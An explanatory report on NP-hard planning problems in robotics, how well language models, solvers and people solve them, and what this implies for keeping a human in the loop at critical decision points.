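# Keeping humans in the loop when robots face computationally hard decisions

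## Hard computational problems in robotics and the human in the loop

Robots that deliver parcels, inspect the seabed or search rubble for survivors need plans for which places to visit and in what order, which robot does which job, and which one waits while another passes. Many of these planning problems are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case exactly in a reasonable time. A common safeguard is to leave critical decisions to a person, which engineers and lawyers call keeping a "human in the loop". The argument for this safeguard mixes a claim about what computers can work out with a claim about who should decide.

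A robot that must visit 20 sites, starting and ending at one of them, has 19 choices for its next stop, then 18, then 17, and so on, which makes 19! possible orders. This counts each round trip twice, once in each direction, so if distances are the same both ways, there are 19!/2 different trips, or about 6.1 × 10^16. A computer that measured a billion trips per second would need almost two years to check them all. Adding one more site multiplies the number of trips by 20 and raises the time to more than 38 years. With 22 sites, it would take about 800 years.

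### P, NP and NP-hard

Finding the shortest path from one site to another is far easier than finding the shortest round trip through every site, the travelling salesman problem. Plus Magazine's *whats your problem* contrasts the two and describes a method for finding the shortest path whose number of steps grows only with the square of the number of points. The growth rate matters because when the number of sites, n, doubles from 20 to 40, n² rises from 400 to 1,600, while 2^n rises from about a million to about a trillion.

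Complexity theory sorts problems by this growth. The theory mostly deals in yes/no questions, so Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* phrases the robot's problem as whether there is a round trip of length at most b, given the distances and a budget b. The class P holds the questions that a computer can always answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows as a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP holds those for which a correct "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time (Hilton, 2012, *Traveling Salesperson*). Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw, which may take a long search to assemble but only a look to check. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and everything in P is also in NP.

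A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. In 1972, Richard Karp proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard because this problem can be translated into it. If the distance between two points is set to 1 when the network links them and 2 when it doesn't, a tour of all n points with length n exists exactly when the network contains such a round trip.

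A robot's operator usually wants the shortest trip rather than a yes-or-no answer. Finding that trip is also NP-hard, and the result lacks the easy check, because adding up 20 distances confirms that a trip is 300 km long without showing that it is the shortest.

Whether P and NP are the same class remains an open question. Most researchers suspect that they differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). AI systems have recently produced work on related questions. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had found a faster method for 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every three-term clause in a list has at least one true term. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the method would take less than exponential time but more than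 polynomial time, and it had passed a computer proof-checker but had not been reviewed by outsiders. In November OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which does not by itself prove P ≠ NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes. On 28 November, Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían* (2026) still treated the main question as open. The robot problems below are NP-hard whether or not P equals NP, because NP-hardness describes how hard a problem is relative to other problems.

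### Which robot problems are this hard

**Routing.** Real missions add conditions to the 20-site trip. In *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues plan for underwater vehicles that carry different sensors, so only some vehicles can do a given task. They model the mission as a "coloured" travelling salesman problem, with several salesmen who may each enter only certain cities. With one vehicle that carries every sensor, this becomes the ordinary travelling salesman problem, so the coloured version is at least as hard.

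In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) define a utility for each pair of robot and task, equal to the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost. They classify task allocation problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the assignment covers only the present moment or extends over time.

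In the simplest combination, with one task per robot, one robot per task, and no planning for future tasks, the Hungarian method from 1955 finds the best assignment in polynomial time. Gerkey and Matarić used it to match 300 robots to 300 tasks in under a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III. When there are more tasks than robots, each robot needs a schedule, and the problem becomes strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small. When tasks need several robots, splitting the robots into the best set of teams is also strongly NP-hard. A depot that must form teams to carry large parcels and also schedule the deliveries faces both problems.

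So a small change in a fleet's job description can turn a problem that an old desktop computer solves exactly into one with no known fast exact method. The scheme also assumes that tasks are independent, which they often are not. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, by Korsah, Stentz and Dias, extends it to tasks whose values and constraints depend on one another.

Yu and LaValle (2015), in *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, study how to move robots across a network of points without collisions. In each time step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point. Two robots may not occupy the same point at once or swap places along the same link. Yu and LaValle show that it is NP-hard to minimise any of these four quantities: the sum of arrival times, the last arrival time, the total distance, and the longest distance that any one robot travels.

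The hardness proof for arrival times encodes a 3-SAT formula as robots and corridors. Each variable becomes a robot that must go through one of two parallel corridors, where the lower stands for "true" and the upper for "false". Each clause becomes a robot that comes from the other side and can use any of three corridors, one for each term in the clause, if the variable robots have left it free. All the robots can arrive without waiting exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. An algorithm that could always plan such traffic quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

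The difficulty of planning optimal paths for many robots comes from robots that share a path in opposite directions. Yu (2015), in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, proves that the problem remains intractable even on networks without crossings. For large fleets, he recommends adding highways and elevated intersections to the building so that fewer robots meet head-on.

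**Long sequences of actions.** In classical planning, the world is a list of facts that are true or false, each action has preconditions and effects, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most theorists believe that it is larger. One reason for the extra difficulty is that a plan can be very long. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and Aalto University's *NP-Completeness* uses it as an example of a problem outside NP because just printing the answer takes exponential time. A computer could not check a plan that long quickly, and a person would take even longer.

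### What NP-hardness leaves open

These results apply to finding exact answers in the worst case. Complexity theorists measure a method by the longest time it takes on any input of a given size, so a few difficult inputs are enough for a problem to be classified as hard. The robot's 20 sites may not form such an input, and the robot may not need the best trip.

The travelling salesman problem itself is the best illustration. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. Like the similar figure of 800 years above, this assumes that the computer tries every tour, which nobody who works on the problem does. In a lecture abstract posted by the IBS Discrete Mathematics Group (2025), William Cook, one of the Waterloo team, wrote that solving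 the problem for 22 cities is "a snap" even on a phone. He and his colleagues found a 178-day walking tour of 81,998 Korean bars and proved that no reordering would save even one second of the estimated walking time.

A heuristic and a solver did this work together. The heuristic, a method that usually finds a good answer quickly but does not guarantee the best one, found the tour. The solver, a program that searches systematically for a feasible or optimal answer to a problem in mathematical form, proved that the tour was optimal. The solver first allows fractional answers, such as sending half a salesman down each of two roads, provided that the fractions arriving at each city sum to one and so do the fractions leaving it. Every genuine tour also obeys this rule, so the shortest fractional answer can never be longer than the shortest tour and gives a lower bound on its length. The solver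 then adds restrictions that rule out fractional answers but no genuine tour, and the bound rises. When the bound meets the length of the heuristic's tour, that tour is optimal.

The value of the best answer found often differs slightly from the proven bound on the best possible value. This difference, usually given as a percentage, is called the optimality gap. The University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* reports a gap of at most 0.0471% for a tour of places across the world. Cook's abstract mentions a route through 136,606,128 stars that is at most 1.00018 times as long as the shortest. The gap is the most by which a tour could fall short of the best possible one, so the tour may still be optimal if the bound is slightly loose.

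Heuristics without such a bound can do worse than they appear to. Suppose robot A is worth 10 on the first task and 9 on the second, while robot B is worth 9 on the first and nothing on the second. The "greedy" heuristic chooses the most valuable pairing first, so it assigns A to the first task and B to the second, for a total of 10. The opposite assignment totals 18. Gerkey and Matarić report that for one-off assignment the greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible total. They also report that it anecdotally does extremely well on real robot problems, though as of 2004 nobody had analysed how well.

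The Korean result may not carry over to robots. The travelling salesman problem has been studied intensely for 70 years, and the computation still ran from December 2024 to March 2025, whereas a rescue team has minutes to plan on a map that keeps changing. Engineers can nevertheless make progress on robot problems with huge numbers of possible plans. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Coordinating Tactical Teams of Autonomous Machines* describes the "combinatorial explosion" that each added robot brings to a joint search. It then describes a reformulation that builds the changing risks into the map and leaves the rest to mixed-integer programming, a standard solver technique. The laboratory reports that this method ran in simulated missions and on live robots in a field exercise. Yu and LaValle likewise mention methods that handle hundreds of robots optimally or nearly so. How well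 current AI systems do on problems like these has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from complexity theory.

A near-optimal plan is useless if the robot cannot carry it out. A plan is feasible if it breaks none of the problem's constraints. For collision-free movement, Yu and LaValle call finding a feasible plan a largely solved issue; the hard part is finding the best one. In other problems, finding a feasible plan can also be hard. If the battery lasts for exactly b kilometres, finding any feasible round trip is the NP-complete question from the start of this section.

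Automatic checks cover only the constraints written into the problem. In *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) list constraints that a plausible machine proposal may violate in a factory: another robot's hold on a workstation, the energy left in a battery, the order of tasks, and a temporary safety stop. Their system automatically checks each proposal against such rules before it takes effect. They prove that an accepted proposal follows the rules the checker tests, provided that the system's record of the factory is sound. They do not claim that the plan is physically safe or the best possible. The checks would miss a floor that has become slippery since the last update, because no constraint describes it.

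### In, on and out of the loop

A person can play several roles in a robot's decisions, usually named for who acts first. With a human in the loop, the system carries out a given decision only after a person has made or approved it. For example, the search robot computes its route and waits for the operator's consent. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The robot sets off, and the operator follows it on a map with a stop button at hand. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene, either because nobody is watching or because events move too fast for the watcher.

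The labels apply to individual decisions more than to whole robots. One robot may steer its wheels with nobody in the loop, follow its route with an operator on the loop, and stop for approval before it enters a stairwell that could collapse. Entering the stairwell is a critical decision point, a step at which a wrong choice could cause serious or irreversible harm, so a person may have to decide. Usage also varies. Ameri and colleagues describe an operator as "in the loop" of mission planning when the operator drafts plans for a solver to improve, which involves helping with the computation rather than approving decisions.

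### The argument for a person at the critical point

Put as an argument, the safeguard rests on three premises:

1. AI systems handle computationally hard problems badly.
2. Their errors at critical decision points are costly.
3. A person at those points improves the outcome.

If all three premises hold, there is good reason to reserve such decisions for people. NP-hardness alone does not establish the first premise, because it concerns exact answers in the worst case and is weak evidence about the instance at hand. The premise may also be true of one kind of AI, such as a program that writes plans as text, but false of another, such as a solver with a proven bound.

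A robot's serious errors often come from facts missing from the problem it was given, rather than from the NP-hardness of solving it. A route 2% longer than the best one uses about 2% more battery, but a route through a stairwell that the map wrongly shows as sound can destroy the robot or kill a survivor. A perfect solver would avoid the extra distance but would still choose the stairwell, because the map doesn't show the damage.

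The third and most important premise is that the person chooses better than the machine, or at least notices its errors more often than he or she spoils its good answers. Showing that the machine errs does not establish this. *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (van Rooij, 2026) holds that human thinking is also subject to the limits of tractable computation, so on this view a problem's hardness alone gives people no advantage.

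People may have another kind of claim to the decision, based on what they value. Yu and LaValle construct a ring on which three robots can all travel clockwise or all travel counterclockwise. If one stretch of the ring is 20 steps long, the clockwise plan brings the last robot home after 21 steps, and the three arrival times add up to 43. The counterclockwise plan takes 24 steps, but its arrival times add up to only 32. These figures are easy to compute, but which plan is better depends on whether the operator cares more about the last arrival or the sum, and a faster computer can't resolve that. An argument for human control based on hardness alone weakens as solvers improve, while one based on values, missing facts or responsibility would hold even if the first premise were false.

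## How well AI systems solve NP-hard problems

AI systems handle computationally hard problems badly when used in some ways but not in others. Most recent tests concern large language models ("language models" below), which are trained on text and produce text, plans or program code. A language model can work out a delivery route by reasoning in text, by stating the problem in mathematical form and calling a solver, or by writing its own search program. It can also run for hours as an agent, a system that takes many steps by itself, and keep testing and improving a program. One model discussed below solved 18.5% of a set of problems by reasoning alone and 70.5% when it could run programs and call solvers.

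### Reasoning alone

A route that leaves out one site or visits one twice is infeasible, however good the rest of it is, whereas a small error in a written summary usually does little harm. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) give this in *MathConstraint* as one reason why such problems are a demanding test for language models.

Longer plans give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with a probability of 99% and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without error about 61% of the time and 200 steps about 13% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a model can check and correct its work, so these figures only illustrate why accuracy tends to fall as plans get longer.

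Larger problems are also harder to search. A solver that reaches a dead end returns to an earlier choice and tries another, but a language model writes its answer piece by piece. According to *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), without a reliable record of what it has tried, the model may commit early to a poor choice and lose track of constraints that link distant parts of the plan.

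Early models did very badly on *NPHardEval* (2023), a benchmark of 900 questions. Its nine tasks include three problems in P, three NP-complete problems and three NP-hard optimisation problems. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives harder questions more weight, twelve models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, averaged 0.24 on the problems in P, 0.25 on the NP-complete problems and 0.02 on the NP-hard ones.

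Complexity class alone does not explain these scores, since the models did no better on problems in P than on NP-complete ones. The form of the answer probably mattered too. Two of the three NP-complete tasks were yes/no questions, such as whether a tour of at most a given length exists, so a model could guess the answer. The optimisation tasks required the model to find the shortest tour itself.

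In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) separated a problem's hardness from its size by varying the number of clauses per variable in random 3-SAT formulas. When there are few clauses, many assignments of true and false satisfy the formula. Almost no formula with many clauses has a solution, and a solver soon reaches a contradiction. Near 4.27 clauses per variable, about half of random formulas have a solution, and solvers take longest.

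Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo did fairly well on formulas far from the critical ratio, but near it gave a correct answer only about 10% of the time when it had to supply the assignment. No formula had more than ten variables, so a computer could solve any of them by trying at most 1,024 assignments. Hazra and colleagues concluded that the model relied on statistical features of the easy formulas, such as their length. They thought a larger model was unlikely to do radically better on the hard ones.

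### The same problem in other words

The next generation of models wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) tested whether such models solve a problem or recall its textbook solution by posing the same problems in different words. One was graph colouring, in which the model must use as few colours as possible to colour the points in a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In an everyday version, a teacher sorts students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together.

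Duchnowski and colleagues also inverted the rules. In inverted colouring, no two *unlinked* points may share a colour. They swapped the linked and unlinked pairs at the same time, so the best colouring stayed the same. For the travelling salesman problem, they asked for the longest tour and replaced each distance d with M − d, where M is the same for every pair of cities. A tour of n cities has n legs, so its new length is nM minus its old length, and the longest tour under the new distances is the shortest under the old ones. A solver given the correct mathematical statement does the same work on either version.

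The language models solved some versions more often than others. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved every textbook colouring problem but only 38% of the inverted ones. GPT-4o, an older model without built-in long reasoning, fell from 60% to below 1%, even after seeing a worked example. Mistaking inverted problems for textbook ones explains little of this drop, since only about 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems, across the three kinds of problem in the study, would have been right for the textbook version. Everyday wording lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy less, by about 3 percentage points on colouring and 12 on the travelling salesman problem.

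These problems were tiny. The largest tours had nine cities, which allow 20,160 round trips, few enough for a computer to check in a moment. DeepSeek-R1 found the shortest tour in 34.7% of the textbook cases, compared with 30.7% for the rule "always go to the nearest unvisited city". For colouring, a simple greedy rule that starts with the most-linked points found the best answer in 98% of cases, far ahead of GPT-4o.

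DeepSeek-R1 failed partly because its answers were limited in length. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 failed attempts in which it used reasoning alone, and in 93 the model reached the limit before it settled on an answer. It often listed as many candidate solutions as it could and checked each one repeatedly. A higher limit would probably help with nine cities, but the number of candidates soon outgrows any limit as cities are added.

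Duchnowski and colleagues cite a more general theorem. If the number of reasoning steps can grow only polynomially with the size of the input, the type of network behind these language models can solve exactly the problems in P. Unless P equals NP, such a model therefore cannot solve every case of an NP-hard problem. The same limit applies to any ordinary program that must finish in polynomial time, not just to language models. The theorem also does not explain errors on problems with nine cities, where exhaustive search is easy.

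### Feasible answers and good answers

A feasible route that is slightly too long may still serve a robot well, but a score that counts only optimal answers treats it as a failure. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured feasibility and quality separately in *NP-Engine*. They used ten tasks with 100 problems each, including planning tours of 45 to 55 cities, scheduling meetings and dividing a network into two equal parts. The quality score compares each answer with the one found by a heuristic designed for the task. A score of 100 means the two are equally good, and an infeasible answer scores zero.

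OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave feasible answers to 91.5% of the problems, with an average quality score of 76.9, compared with 62.1% and 36.2 for GPT-4o. On the two route-planning tasks, only 74% of o3's answers were feasible, and its quality score was 65.1. Because infeasible answers count as zero, its feasible routes must have averaged about 88% of the heuristic's quality. They could fall further short of the best possible routes, because the heuristic's answers may not be optimal.

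For tours, this heuristic builds several routes by repeatedly going to the nearest unvisited city, then makes small changes until none improves the routes or time runs out. A fleet operator could run such a program on an ordinary computer. On this evidence, using a language model to solve a standard routing problem by reasoning in text would have been a poor choice in 2025.

Li and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that earn a reward. Its share of feasible answers rose from 29.6% to 93.1%, higher than o3's. On route planning, 98.2% of its answers were feasible, but its routes were less than a third as good as the heuristic's, with a quality score of 28.9.

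The reward affects this gap. In a follow-up with the same main scores, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, compared a reward that depends on quality with one that records only whether an answer is feasible. The model trained with the feasibility reward produced feasible answers 86.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the model trained with the quality reward. Average quality was 17.8 with the feasibility reward and 46.6 with the quality reward. An operator who approved every plan that passed a constraint check would have noticed little difference between the two models.

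### What newer models can do without tools

In the more recent *MathConstraint*, Pati and colleagues tested 12 models on 329 problems of 39 types, including scheduling, placement and graph colouring. For each problem, a model had to produce a valid solution or correctly state that none existed. A solver had already determined whether each problem had a solution, and it checked every proposed solution against the constraints.

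The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 66.9% of the problems by reasoning alone, and only two others passed 50%. A program that always answered "impossible" would have scored 30.7%, because that share of the problems has no solution. Three of the 12 models scored lower.

These scores understate what the models can do on ordinary problems, because Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed. On an easier set of 266 problems, GPT-5.5 scored 87.6%. Hazra and colleagues' forecast that larger models would gain little on hard problems now looks doubtful, although *MathConstraint* did not repeat the 3-SAT test they based it on.

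Judging whether a solution existed was much easier than finding one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run without extended reasoning, judged this correctly in 72% of cases but gave a fully correct answer in only 18.5%. It often declared a problem solvable and then offered a solution that broke a constraint.

### Calling a solver

When a language model calls a solver, the model translates the problem and the solver searches for the answer. For the 20-site trip, the model could define a yes/no variable for each possible leg, require the robot to enter and leave each site exactly once, rule out separate loops, and ask for the smallest total distance. Duchnowski and colleagues point out that the work of translating grows only in proportion to the length of the problem's description, while the search may grow exponentially.

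The advantage was already clear with GPT-4 Turbo. Hazra and colleagues presented 3-SAT formulas as restaurant orders, in which each variable was a dish and each clause was a diner's likes and dislikes. When the model only had to translate these preferences for the solver MiniSAT, accuracy was nearly 100% at every ratio of clauses to variables, including the critical one.

Using a solver also keeps accuracy from dropping on problems that simple rules get wrong. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. GPT-4o, shown a worked example, solved 50% of random knapsack problems by reasoning alone but only 14.7% of problems that a greedy rule gets wrong. When it wrote a formal model for a solver, it solved 89.3% of the random problems and 92% of the others.

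Models can still make mistakes when translating a problem for a solver. With a solver, GPT-4o found the shortest tour in 86% of textbook cases, but in only about 49% when Duchnowski and colleagues described the same problem as a daily task schedule, an exercise plan or a seating arrangement. It scored below 5% on textbook colouring with 12 or 15 points, even with the solver. Using the solver raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 34.7% to 82% on textbook tours but lowered it from 100% to 91.3% on textbook colouring.

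In *MathConstraint*, models could also run Python programs, with general-purpose solvers installed, for up to eight rounds before answering. With these tools, the six leading models in the test gained 28 percentage points on average.

| Model | Solved by reasoning alone | Solved with Python and solvers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
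| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% |

Across all 12 models, the average gain from access to a solver was only about 20 points, because some models gained almost nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 39.5% to 41.3%, and on the easier set it fell from 82.7% to 71.8%. A solver helps only a model that can state the problem correctly, find its own programming errors and stop in time to answer.

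The number of rounds also affected scores. When Pati and colleagues replayed the recorded attempts and cut them off after four rounds instead of eight, some models' scores fell by up to 37 points. Models told of the tighter limit in advance might have adjusted to it, so the true loss could be smaller. Even so, we should not expect the scores these models reached with more time when a robot team needs a new plan within a minute.

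### Writing a search program

A language model can also write the search procedure itself. The code must then specify which options to try first, which to skip, and when to stop. Each of these choices can introduce an error that does not arise when the model only describes the problem and a solver does the search.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,577 instances of 100 kinds of problem, including bus driver scheduling, warehouse location and vehicle routing. In one condition, the model wrote a complete search program in Python without a solver. In the other two, it described the problem for the same solver from Google's OR-Tools, using Python in one and MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints, in the other. Each program had 256 seconds per instance. An answer counted as correct only if it met every constraint and, for optimisation problems, was optimal.

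The table gives the share of all instances solved correctly and, in brackets, the share of returned answers that were correct.

| Model | Own search program | Solver through Python | Solver through MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% (81.2%) | 70.2% (89.3%) | 52.2% (92.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% (85.6%) | 71.6% (87.8%) | 54.4% (92.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% (60.9%) | 43.9% (83.9%) | 30.0% (88.8%) |

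All three models solved the most problems when they called the solver through Python. They gave fewer correct answers when they called the same solver through MiniZinc, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models being less familiar with that language. But the answers they did return through MiniZinc were the most reliable.

The figures in brackets matter most to an operator, who can see when a program crashes or times out but may not notice that a finished plan is wrong. When GPT-5.3-Codex wrote its own search program, almost one in five of the answers it returned was wrong. When it used the solver through Python, about one in nine was wrong, which is still high for a decision that could destroy a robot.

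Wang and colleagues then asked the models to make their programs efficient as well as correct. The median speed-up was only 3% to 12%, and many instances ran more slowly. When DeepSeek-V3.2 used the solver through Python, the share of instances it solved correctly fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. The two stronger models solved about as many instances as before with that method, although correctness dropped sharply on some problems.

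The paper calls this pattern the "heuristic trap". When models wrote their own search programs, they sometimes replaced a complete search with a local one that can stop at a mediocre answer. When they used a solver, they sometimes added limits they had not verified, or constraints that ruled out valid answers.

A sensible-looking limit can rule out the best plan. For example, two robots might share five deliveries of one minute each and one delivery of five minutes. The best plan gives the long delivery to one robot and the five short ones to the other, so both finish after five minutes. If the model speeds up the search by adding a rule that no robot may make more than three deliveries, one robot must take the long delivery and two short ones, and the work takes seven minutes. The solver would correctly report that seven minutes is optimal for the problem it received.

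Repeated testing did not reliably remove such errors. The models had up to four rounds to revise their programs, but the tests checked only whether a program ran, returned an answer in the right form and finished a harder instance in time, not whether its answer matched a known correct one. Wang and colleagues recommend using the language model mainly to state the variables, constraints and goal, and having developers check any search shortcuts separately before using them.

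### Improving a program over hours

An agent can work around some of these problems if it can score its own attempts. It writes a program, runs it on sample problems, keeps the changes that raise the score, and repeats. Wang and colleagues note that reported successes with this method usually depend on an automatic score for the particular problem, many attempts by the model, and freedom to specialise in one family of problems.

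Language models still do worse on larger problems when given more attempts. Duchnowski and colleagues tested OPRO, a method that asks a language model to improve its answers over up to 80 calls. On traveling salesman problems in textbook form, OPRO with GPT-4o found the shortest tour every time for five cities but only 36% of the time for nine. However, OPRO improves individual answers, while an agent that improves a program can leave the search to ordinary code.

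Such agents do well in heuristic programming contests. The Japanese company AtCoder runs contests in which participants write programs for optimisation problems and earn points for the quality of the programs' answers. In its ten-hour heuristic final in July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's system by about 9.5%, but the system finished ahead of the other human finalists. Later that year, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won the contest AHC058 against 804 human participants, using about $1,300 of computing.

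These results weaken the claim that AI systems are generally bad at hard optimisation problems. However, each comes from a single contest with a complete problem statement and an automatic score. Hours of improvement could be worthwhile for a depot that routes the same fleet every day. A rescue team could not wait that long after a corridor collapses, but it could use a program an agent had prepared in advance, as long as the situation fits the program's assumptions.

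### From benchmarks to robot plans

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on classical planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. GPT-5 solved about as many of the standard tasks as LAMA, an established classical planner. All three language models did worse when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones.

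Robots that share a workspace add many more constraints. A plan for ten robots over 100 time steps contains 1,000 positions. Any of the 45 pairs of robots could collide in each step, so there are 4,500 possible collisions, not counting those between robots that swap places. A language model that reasons in text has to avoid all of these collisions as it writes the plan. A program can check for them in a fraction of a second, and specialised planners for many robots already exist, so there is little reason to ask a language model to write out every move.

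A language model can be more useful for translating an operator's instructions into a formal problem. For example, "Keep the heavy robots off the bridge until the inspection is finished" restricts which robots may cross and for how long, and a planner needs both stated precisely. The same kind of translation caused trouble in the tests with solvers, and an operator's instructions may also refer to things that no benchmark describes.

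### Limits that remain with solvers and current models

The time a solver needs for a problem is often a poor guide to whether a language model will fail it. In *MathConstraint*, the solver that established the correct answers took at most 2.52 seconds on half of the problems, but more than ten minutes on the slowest 1%. Solving time correlated only weakly with the models' accuracy (about −0.15, both with and without tools). Many of the models' errors are therefore weak evidence about NP-hardness, and a person need not take over a decision just because a language model failed to reach it by reasoning.

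Solvers can still take too long on hard instances. Pati and colleagues gave their reference solver up to an hour per problem and left out any it could not finish, so their scores do not cover those problems. For a large fleet with a short deadline, the operator may have to accept the best plan found so far and check its optimality gap.

Errors in the formal problem are a more serious limit. Duchnowski and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1 to use a solver. In 41 of them, the model kept writing after it had given its answer, and in 32 the program had a Python error. A user would notice most of these failures. In another 20, the model had copied the problem incorrectly, often by omitting links in a network or adding false ones. If a false link in a robot's map represented a door that does not exist, a solver could find the shortest route through it, and that route would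 pass an automatic check based on the same map.

The checks in these tests were reliable because the researchers started with a correct formal version of each problem. A robot operator usually has only a description in words and a map that may be out of date. An independent check would need a second source, such as a map that the language model did not write or a new sensor reading.

Some of the information a solver needs may not exist until someone decides it. Duchnowski and colleagues give the example of a tourist with limited time in Paris, who would have to assign every museum a numerical satisfaction value before a solver could choose the best selection. They suggest dialogue systems that work out the problem with the user. A rescue operator would similarly have to say how many minutes of delay to accept for a given reduction in risk to a survivor.

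## How well people solve NP-hard problems, and what they add to a solver

When a solver runs out of time, or a language model returns a plan that breaks a constraint, handing the decision to an operator helps if the operator can find a better plan for the same problem or knows something relevant that the problem statement leaves out. An operator may offer only one of these. For example, someone who draws poor routes may still be the only person who knows that a stairwell has collapsed.

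### Why hardness binds people too

NP-hardness describes the relation between a problem's inputs and their correct answers, so it does not depend on who or what solves the problem. Unless P equals NP, no step-by-step procedure, whether run by a computer or a human brain, can solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time for every input.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, consider what NP-hardness implies for theories of the human mind. Many theories in cognitive science explain an ability, such as making sense of a scene, by assuming that people find the best possible interpretation of what they see. Computing that interpretation is often NP-hard, yet people understand most scenes almost at once. If the mind works by computation and P differs from NP, people cannot be finding the best answer for every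 possible input, so a theory that requires this is wrong or too broad.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that NP-hardness limits human intuition even if the brain is not an ordinary computer. NP-hardness carries over to other kinds of computation, they say, including neural networks, and even quantum computers could not solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Most researchers believe this about quantum computers, though nobody has proved it. Claims that soap films quickly find the shortest network linking a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem, have not held up.

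Calling the process unconscious doesn't help either, because an unconscious procedure still takes steps. Evolution or practice could have stored some answers in advance, but a building that collapsed this morning presents a new problem. People and computers can both use heuristics, but a fast heuristic for an intractable problem must fail to give the exact answer on infinitely many inputs.

Restricting the inputs can make a hard problem manageable. In her 2026 essay, van Rooij describes "fixed-parameter tractable" problems, whose solving time grows explosively only with some quantity k that stays small, and polynomially with the input size n. If a method takes 2^k × n² steps, an input with n = 100 and k = 10 needs about 10 million steps, whereas a method that takes 2^n steps would need more than 10^30. For a round trip on a flat map, k could be the number of sites in the interior, because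 the shortest tour always visits the outermost sites in their order around the edge.

People may be quick at everyday problems because those problems have restrictions of this kind. A solver can exploit the same restrictions, so people gain no advantage from them in principle. By van Rooij's definition, an algorithm also leaves no steps unspecified for a person to fill in. If a planning system passes its hardest step to an operator, the operator still has to carry out that step, and has no shortcut without new information.

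The argument holds only if thinking is a form of computation, which some philosophers reject. It also doesn't show that a person will do worse than a particular program on a particular map, so researchers have to test people on the problems to find out.

### Tours drawn by eye

In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems with Varying Numbers of Nodes* (2006), Dry, Lee and colleagues asked 40 people to draw the shortest round trip through points on a screen. Each person drew one tour at each of 12 sizes, from 10 to 120 points. They could take as long as they liked, undo any line, and join the points in any order. After each tour, they saw how much longer it was than the estimated shortest tour.

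The average excess grew with the number of points and levelled off at about 11% for tours of more than 70 points. Drawing time rose almost linearly, by about 1.7 seconds per point, from roughly 23 seconds for 10 points to three and a half minutes for 120. To exclude the time spent moving the mouse, Dry and colleagues had five other people trace finished tours and subtracted their times, which left about 1.1 seconds of thinking per point.

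These are impressive results for a few minutes of unaided work, since 120 points allow about 10^196 tours. The nearly constant time per point suggests that people search at most a tiny share of them. They seem to use a heuristic that needs little computation and relies on seeing the whole pattern at once. Dry and colleagues compared people's times with the growth rates of several standard computer heuristics and found that the running times of most of these heuristics would grow much faster as points were added.

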